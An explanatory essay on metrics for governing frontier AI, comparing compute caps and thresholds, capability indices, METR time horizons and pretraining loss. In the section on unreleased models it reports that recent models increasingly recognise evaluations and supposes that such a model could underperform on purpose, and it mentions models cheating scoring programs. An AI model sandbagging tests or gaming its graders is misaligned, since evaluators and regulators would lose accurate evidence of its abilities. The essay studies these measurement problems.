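In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph goes further and proposes a limit on the total compute used for high-stakes training runs. The proposal is modeled on the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005 and whose covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47%. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, set the cap for a given period, and auction permits that developers could trade. Christoph calls compute "an even better measuring stick" than carbon because cloud companies already meter it and bill for it by the hour.

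The number of permits each developer needs would also depend on a risk multiplier, based on independent evaluators' judgment of its safeguards. A developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same number of FLOP. With permits for 10^27 FLOP, the industry could run 2 × 10^27 FLOP if every developer had a multiplier of 0.5, but only 5 × 10^26 if every developer had a multiplier of 2.

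In this scheme, only the risk multiplier reflects danger, and it is not a measurement of compute. Carbon markets also need weights to compare methane with CO2, but those come largely from physics. Evaluators would have to work out the risk multiplier from tests and judgement, which is the kind of measurement that compute was supposed to make unnecessary. Christoph acknowledges that "Compute is not harm" and that permits would be one layer among several. The scheme still has much to recommend it as a way to make safety work profitable.

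### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have mostly used compute more modestly, as a threshold above which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first such threshold, but President Trump later revoked the order.

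These thresholds can be justified even if compute doesn't measure risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using them as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, and an inspector can verify it afterwards, but nobody can yet estimate a model's dangerous abilities before training it. Large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

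How good a filter needs to be depends on what happens to the models it catches. Under SB 53, companies mostly have to document how they manage risk and disclose evidence, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the law into practice. Catching a harmless model therefore creates some paperwork for its developer, while nobody outside the company looks at a dangerous model that the filter misses. So a regulator should accept many false alarms, and a rough filter is reasonable.

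### What compute does well

Compute does better than the other AI numbers on the tests for measurement and addition. FLOP have a true zero, and twice as many FLOP is twice as much arithmetic. The FLOP of two runs can be added, and so can the capacities of two data centres. A government could cap total compute and divide the cap among companies, which would make no sense with test scores.

Even so, outsiders can't measure training compute with an instrument, as they can CO2. Most AI companies keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, so outside estimates can be far off. The law journal article also found no agreed standard for what to count. Estimates usually cover only the final run of pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. The EU counts everything that enhances the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so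 the same model can have two different totals that are both correct.

The number of operations in a training run also depends on the number format. Chips do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts the difference at about twofold on older chips and 4.4-fold on Rubin, Nvidia's new generation. The 29-day run above would therefore come to about 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit but only 5 × 10^25 in 16-bit, with the same chips, time and electricity bill. Regulators could fix this by weighting operations by precision. Without such a rule, a company close to a threshold can choose a number format that puts it above or below.

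Christoph raises a more familiar form of gaming, in which developers split a large run into pieces that each stay under the threshold. Nardo had tried to prevent this by counting the FLOP of the model a developer starts from and adding up the FLOP of models merged into one. Such rules can probably keep splitting under control, because developers can't easily hide their total computation from whoever sells it to them.

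Gaming by the use of better algorithms is harder to stop, because it is also just good engineering.

### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

If training efficiency doubles every nine months, the compute needed to train a model with a given ability halves in the same period. A tenfold reduction takes log2(10), or about 3.3, halvings, which is about 30 months. An ability that required 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would therefore require 10^25 by the middle of 2029. To keep covering models with that ability, a regulator would have to lower the compute threshold by about 60% every year.

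The nine-month estimate predates the latest models, so progress may well be faster now. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient, slightly more than the 2.5 times a year that the older estimate implies. If progress were twice as fast as that estimate, a tenfold saving in computing power would take 15 months.

Nardo proposed a correction for this problem in 2023. If a new method cuts the FLOP needed for a particular score by some factor, the regulator multiplies the counted FLOP of every model that uses it by the same factor to get an "effective" footprint. This makes the target far stricter than its limit of 58% annual growth suggests. If algorithms double in efficiency every nine months, they improve by 0.4 OOMs a year. The effective footprint is allowed to grow by only 0.2 OOMs a year, so the actual FLOP in the largest run would have to fall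 by 0.2 OOMs, or 37%, each year. The 2026 cap would be about 1.6 × 10^23 actual FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^24.

The correction also removes compute's main advantage. Finding the factor requires training models with the old and new methods and comparing their scores, so the physical count now depends on a benchmark. There may also be no single factor. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one method gives a 1.1-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold saving at 10^25. A regulator who tested that method on small models would badly underestimate its effect on a frontier model.

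### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed that Anthropic used more computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure had a competitive downside.

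Anthropic had already told the writer Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the note on his blog. Later models were much better, but most of those released in 2026 were still below the threshold.

Training compute now tracks AI ability much less well than pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which has been so fast that it has driven most of the growth in ability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, highlights Kaplan's claim that, as AI makes research more productive, a company that put no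 limits on its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run.

Kaplan says compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate artificial data and do reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Most of that work is spread over many runs.

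"Most" allows for exceptions. Nesov notes that McCandlish's statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models using more than 10^26, and that nobody outside the company knows which number format the count is based on. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the low totals could have reflected a shift of effort into that later stage.

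If Anthropic's figure is right, a 10^26 threshold misses many of the models that the laws were meant to catch. McCandlish gave the example of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which fell outside the scope of regulation because of the compute threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it trains more efficiently, and considers that appropriate. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would bind it more tightly, though nobody can check the comparison while the competitors' figures stay secret.

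David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would hurt small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the leading models' level, roughly 10^27. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an earlier post in which Sacks predicted that a bill Anthropic had drafted would in time cover most of Silicon Valley.

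Sacks and Anthropic both describe real trends. Chips get cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, and a fixed threshold will cover developers who are nowhere near the frontier. Algorithms improve, so models trained below any fixed threshold will eventually match dangerous models that were trained above it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, it falls a hundredfold in five years. If the best models now take 10^27 FLOP, a 10^25 threshold would cover new models of that ability until about the end of 2031, and a 10^26 threshold only until the middle of 2029. Restricting the rule to large companies, as Anthropic suggests, addresses part of Sacks's complaint, but coverage would then depend partly on company size rather than on compute alone.

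### Same FLOP, different prospects

Compute fails the sufficiency test. According to McCandlish's account of Anthropic's efficiency, two companies can each use 5 × 10^25 FLOP and produce models of quite different ability.

Two identical models can also pose different risks depending on how they are deployed. A model running as a hundred copies on a university's machines has the same training compute as it would running as a million agents, because training compute leaves out the computation used to run a model. A single request takes very little, but for a system with hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed the training run by several orders of magnitude. The chip stock captures some of this, since every copy needs chips to run on. Training compute and chip stock together are therefore a better measure than either alone, which fits Kalman's point that a state is a collection of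 numbers. They still leave out the quality of the algorithms, which companies keep secret, and whether the model's files are secured or free for anyone to download.

Some proposals for international agreements depend heavily on compute being a sufficient measure of risk, or nearly so. Under Plan A, which backslashN describes, developers would publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, there are more such clusters to watch and secret projects become easier. Nesov replies that the size of this problem depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If a top model needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of early 2026, it would still need 10^26 after a threefold saving from newer methods.

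That reply points to the best remaining argument for compute, which is that a small enough amount can rule out danger even when a large amount doesn't imply it. Nobody has trained a frontier model on a laptop, and a government that knew where all the large clusters were would know where the next frontier model could come from. Nothing else about AI offers an upper limit that is so easy to inspect. But the limit has to state the date it applies to, because the amount of compute that is safely too small gets smaller every year.

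### From FLOP to harm

The link to harm is even weaker. Physicists can estimate how much warming a doubling of CO2 causes, but no one can make a comparable estimate of the harm from a doubling of FLOP. The closest equivalent is the scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as its developer uses more compute, data and parameters. These laws are smooth and fairly reliable for a given method, but they cover only text prediction.

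Abilities improve less smoothly with compute. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Others reply that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, since people care whether a self-driving car crashes, not how close it came to avoiding the crash. Either way, nobody could have predicted from FLOP alone when the ability would appear. Estimating a death toll from an ability also requires information that compute doesn't measure, such as who has access to the model and whether anyone notices what they are doing with it.

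Newer proposals measure how companies divide their computing power rather than the size of a training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing in chip-hours and label the purpose of each job, so that outsiders can see what share goes into making models more capable. In their example, a company that slows down cuts that share from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also includes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public. Measuring allocation fits Kaplan's point that experiments now matter more than any one run, and it tracks ongoing effort that a company can reduce.

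It also gives companies a reason to mislabel their work. Dean and Larsen think that the basic version of their method would not withstand that pressure, but that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors would still have to decide which research counts as making models more capable, and the share of computing power a company uses for that research could fall while the total amount kept growing. If a company cut that share from 66% to 20% while its stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be doing as much capabilities research as before after about 16 months.

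## Testing capability scores

Capability scores measure what a model can do, which is much closer to the source of danger than the FLOP used to train it. The best-known chart of such scores comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In 2026 Jacob Steinhardt, who works on AI safety, likened it to Keeling's CO2 record and suggested that it could guide strategy on AI risk in the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which re-analyses METR's data, reports this comparison and notes that METR's chart, unlike Keeling's, plots a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement of a physical quantity.

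### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark can only separate models that find it neither trivial nor impossible. If two models both score 0%, or both score 100%, nobody can tell which is better. Models improve so fast that most benchmarks are useful for a few years at best, so Epoch AI's index joins many of them into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

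C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Solving the formula for capability gives a model's distance from that difficulty, which is ln(score / (1 − score)) divided by the benchmark's slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is about one unit below the difficulty and a model that scores 88% is about two units above it, so they are about three units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only about 1.5 units apart.

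Nobody knows these quantities in advance. A computer starts with guesses and adjusts them all together until the formula reproduces the real scores as closely as possible. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. The fitted scores of two models can be compared even if the models never took the same test, as long as enough other models took the tests each one took.

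The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The paper fixed the scale by giving one language benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### How METR measures a time horizon

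METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs. The model usually finishes several times faster.

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task, and times them. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks, with about four attempts at each. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's estimate instead.

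The AI model then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. Take an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so log2(t) is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, and the horizon is only 26 minutes. The same model has a horizon of over two hours or under half an hour, depending on how reliable it has to be.

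*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

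### Two curves for the same models

The capability index has risen in nearly a straight line, at about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. The time horizon has risen exponentially. Someone who sees only the index might conclude that AI is improving steadily, and someone who sees only the time horizon might conclude that it is racing away, but both charts describe the same models. The Rosetta Stone paper even gives a formula that converts one into the other fairly well:

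horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Starting from GPT-4's index of 1.60 and adding 0.55 a year gives these figures:

| Year | Index | Gain in the year | Time horizon | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

Each year's gain in hours is 7.6 times the previous year's, while the index rises by the same amount every year. To choose between the columns, we would need to know in which one equal steps represent equal gains in ability, and we can't determine that from the test results.

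The spacing of the index comes from the logistic curve. On that curve, for a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% is a step of 2.0 units, and going from 98% to 99.8% is a step of 2.3. Test designers sometimes use an S-shaped curve derived from the bell curve instead, which gives steps of 1.2 and 0.8. Which improvement is larger therefore depends on the choice of curve. The two curves look almost the same, and benchmark scores near 100% are rarely precise enough to show which fits better.

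The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Most adults recall 7 × 8 in about a second but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a graduate mathematics exam. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need, a model that improves by one step a year will show exponential growth in hours, and that growth will partly reflect how people work. A task's length also depends on who is timed. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long experts take, because its contractors know less about each task than professionals know about their daily work.

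Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and two and a half months later Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve. If every hour of horizon represented the same amount of ability, AI would have gained more ability in those months than in its whole previous history, which would be strange.

Using the logarithm of the horizon removes that oddity, but equal steps on the log scale are still not equally difficult. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted the relationship from the data and predicted held-out results better. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

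This matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the table above, progress in hours more than doubles every year, while progress on the index never speeds up. The main public evidence for the doubled pace comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. The index is a reasonable choice because a change in pace is easiest to see on a scale where past progress was a straight line. But "twice as fast" then means twice as many index points a year, and nobody knows how much more ability that is.

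### What survives a change of scale

Both measures still rank models sensibly and carry some information about trends. Assuming a logistic curve turns steady gains in the number of solved tasks into exponential gains in hours, so *How to game the METR plot* is partly right that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from that assumption. But the calculation doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so it can't make models improve at a steady pace. They accept the exponential growth as a real finding.

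The speed of the trend is also more reliable than any single point on it. METR treats its human timings as exact, so ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the chart with the uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all the timings equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task difficulty would change the slope, so the true doubling time could be different if METR's strongest contractors did the hardest tasks. Only METR has the data to check this.

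Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 on three of four measures: the capability index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and a score made from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, also improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code for a machine-learning problem without outside tools.

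A sudden bend at a known date is better evidence that progress sped up than a gradual curve is. Converting one smooth scale into another can make a straight line curve gently, but it can't produce a corner. Joining two sets of tasks can produce one. METR's short and long tasks come from different collections, and if the long ones separate models more sharply, progress will appear to speed up when models reach them. The capability index has a similar weakness, since researchers write new benchmarks to tell the latest models apart. The measures could therefore agree partly because they share a flaw.

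Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. It is fairly safe to say that AI improved faster in those subjects after 2024, but saying the same of AI in general would be a much bigger claim.

### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on publicly available models' abilities that matter for AI research. Its title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities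 are still improving exponentially.

Models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, which its own staff normally do, and the staff did not consider any of the results clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model at any task a program can grade, but there is no such program for choosing a good research question.

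Measurement is getting harder partly because evaluators are running out of hard tasks. METR's suite has few very long tasks, and more of their human completion times are guesses, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. Timing long tasks is also expensive. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, so having four people attempt one month-long task would take 680 hours of skilled labour. Newsroom America gives the doubling time of the original chart as four months, so the best models would improve considerably while they worked.

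The meaning of a long horizon is unclear too. METR (2026) notes that all of its more realistic software tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months need collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it could do one entirely alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks have the model work back and forth with a person.

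Automatic grading also becomes less reliable as tasks become more realistic. METR's *Notes* include a study of bug fixes that AI agents wrote for real software. The fixes had passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. METR can use human judges instead, but they are slower and may disagree with each other.

Replacing old tasks with better ones changes the measurement. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating (METR, 2026). METR can re-test old models on the new tasks while those models are still available, but it can't convert an old horizon into a new one by arithmetic, the way NOAA can convert old CO2 readings.

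### What the scores leave out

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the capability index combines benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these benchmarks measures harm, although a model that scored well on all of them would probably be useful to someone planning to cause it.

A single number also hides differences between models. The Rosetta Stone paper found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Two models with the same index could therefore differ a good deal in how well they write malicious software, for example. The index fails the sufficiency test on ability alone, even without considering who has access to the model or what safeguards it has.

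Time horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving was growing much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from the capability index with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of someone's job. But anyone using the horizon to predict real-world effects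 has to correct for this gap, which Naam finds is growing.

### What "cumulative capability" could mean

The capability of the best AI model is a maximum, like the world record for the mile, rather than a stock that builds up and drains away like CO2 in the atmosphere. No natural process removes ability from the world. A company can delete a model, but its staff still know how they made it, and their published papers remain available. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can't recall the copies other people downloaded. A halt to new training would keep that maximum where it is but wouldn't lower it.

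Adding up the scores of all models doesn't give a meaningful total. Ten models that score 130 on the public index total 1,300, while eight that score 150 total 1,200. But the index's zero is arbitrary, so one could subtract 100 from every score. The ten weaker models would then total 300 and the eight stronger ones 400, reversing the order. Time horizons have a true zero, but their sum isn't meaningful either. METR says that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task.

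The number of copies in use is a more promising quantity. Computing capacity limits it, so someone with access to the data centres could estimate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. But extra copies are only a partial substitute for ability. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a single copy would solve about 50% of all the tasks. Either a thousand or a million copies would solve about 67%, if someone could pick out the right answers.

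The number of people with access to a capable model is the quantity most like atmospheric CO2, at least for models with published weights, because each download adds a holder and hardly anything removes one. But when people use a model through a company's servers, the company can cut off access the same day. Counting people also gives everyone equal weight, although one skilled poisoner poses more risk than a million children using the model for schoolwork. The count would also be hard to make, since people can pass on the files without telling anyone.

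These quantities often move differently after the same event:

| Event | Best model | Copies in use | People with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a stronger model and keeps it secret | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| A company buys more chips to run an existing model | No change | Rises | No change |
| A company publishes the weights of an older model | No change | Rises by an unknown amount | Rises permanently |
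| A company closes its public service | No change | Falls | Falls |

All four events could change the risk, but none of the three quantities changes in all four. Anyone who says that cumulative capability is rising should therefore say which quantity they mean.

### Unreleased models and models that recognise tests

Outsiders can't test the strongest models, because companies use them internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. METR warns that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Counting unreleased models can also change the apparent trend. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not changed. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

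Those internal figures are public because Anthropic let METR examine its research. METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, and few companies would have allowed the study at all, but no other group can repeat the measurement the way NOAA and Scripps repeat each other's CO2 readings.

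A score also depends on how hard the evaluators try. A model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. It then checks that the model had enough room to work, and its staff review any run in which the model may have cheated the scoring program. The process takes at least one to two weeks. Another team with more time or a better scaffold might get a higher score from the same model.

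Some models can also recognise a test. *Notes* summarises a November 2026 study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 36 tests of capability and 19 tests of alignment, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. The summary does not report that any model hid its abilities, but a model that knows when evaluators are measuring its abilities could do badly on purpose, and the evaluators might see only a low score. So although an honestly earned high score shows that a model has an ability, a low score may only show that nobody has yet got the model to use it.

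## Testing pretraining loss, the number OpenAI proposed in 2026

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model continues a piece of text, which is all the model can do before it learns to follow instructions. A developer can calculate the loss at that stage without choosing tasks, building a scaffold or getting the model to do its best. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies use this number to agree on limits to their own training.

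### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Someone shows the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and does the same for the other tokens. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

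loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", then "like" 40%, then "chocolate" 10%. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms, 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, which is 2.07. A better model that gives "chocolate" 20% instead of 10% has a loss of 1.84. A model that gave every correct token 100% would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is 7.9 for the first model and 6.3 for the second. VIPS's *Perplexity*, a study guide, interprets a perplexity of K as choosing among K equally likely tokens, so the first model's uncertainty is about that of a choice among eight. The "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's chart is another name for the loss.

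Loss also measures compression. A program can store a likely token in fewer bits than a surprising one, so a good predictor of text can be turned into a good compressor. By OpenAI's measurements, its loss has fallen from about 0.99 to about 0.76 since 2022. That fall, from 1.43 bits per token to 1.10, would shrink a compressed file of a million tokens from about 179 kilobytes to 137, not counting the size of the model. As a measure of compression, loss has a true zero and equal steps, but this doesn't establish that equal steps in loss are equal steps in anything else.

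### Pachocki's proposal

The proposal comes from Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026. Pachocki argues that modern AI looks like a collection of techniques but gets most of its intelligence from one simple process, training a compressor on a huge amount of data. On this view, anyone who wants to follow AI progress should track how the compressor improves.

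OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. The loss was about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732, according to 机器之心.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, and would then set the next limit. In the same passage, which Davidmanheim quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

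According to 机器之心, Pachocki prefers loss to other numbers because it reflects a broad range of abilities, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and can be an early sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before they start reinforcement learning, which Pachocki thinks may be the riskier stage.

Unlike compute, loss also reflects better algorithms. A fixed compute threshold covers less as training gets more efficient, but a loss threshold of 0.75 would still cover a model that reached it with a tenth of the usual FLOP. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, attributes this argument to a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many schemes for slowing AI development. OpenAI's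 chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's article the most important thing it had published in some time.

By adding "and other measurements," Pachocki concedes that loss isn't enough by itself. He also concedes that he does not know which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of unseen code is small. When critics attacked the details, several OpenAI employees replied that the company was not yet making a specific proposal.

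### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 and published the company's loss curve going back to the first Claude model. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when its pretraining ends, but objects to using it as a limit.

The first reason is that loss doesn't register anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. These are the figures 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts, with AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, in the last column:

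| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies use different test text, so the Claude losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. Within each company, models with nearly the same loss differ by up to 22 points on the index.

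Suppose the industry had agreed in 2024 on a limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale. GPT-4.5, at 0.876, would have crossed it, and OpenAI would have had to stop. The o3 model, at 0.902, would have been allowed, although it scores 12 points higher. OpenAI could also have kept improving models like o3 for a long time without approaching the limit. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. METR's time horizons grew steeply over the same period, so the limit would probably have missed most of the progress.

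A defender of loss could call this comparison unfair to GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put far more reinforcement learning into o3. The same training on GPT-4.5's better base might have produced a stronger model than o3. This fits Raschka's account, in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it. On that reading, loss measures a model's potential, which could be worth limiting. But a regulator would still need another number for the models people are using.

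Anthropic's recent models also give loss more support than Kaplan's examples do. Here are the company's models from June to November 2026 for which 机器之心 gives both figures, in order of loss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
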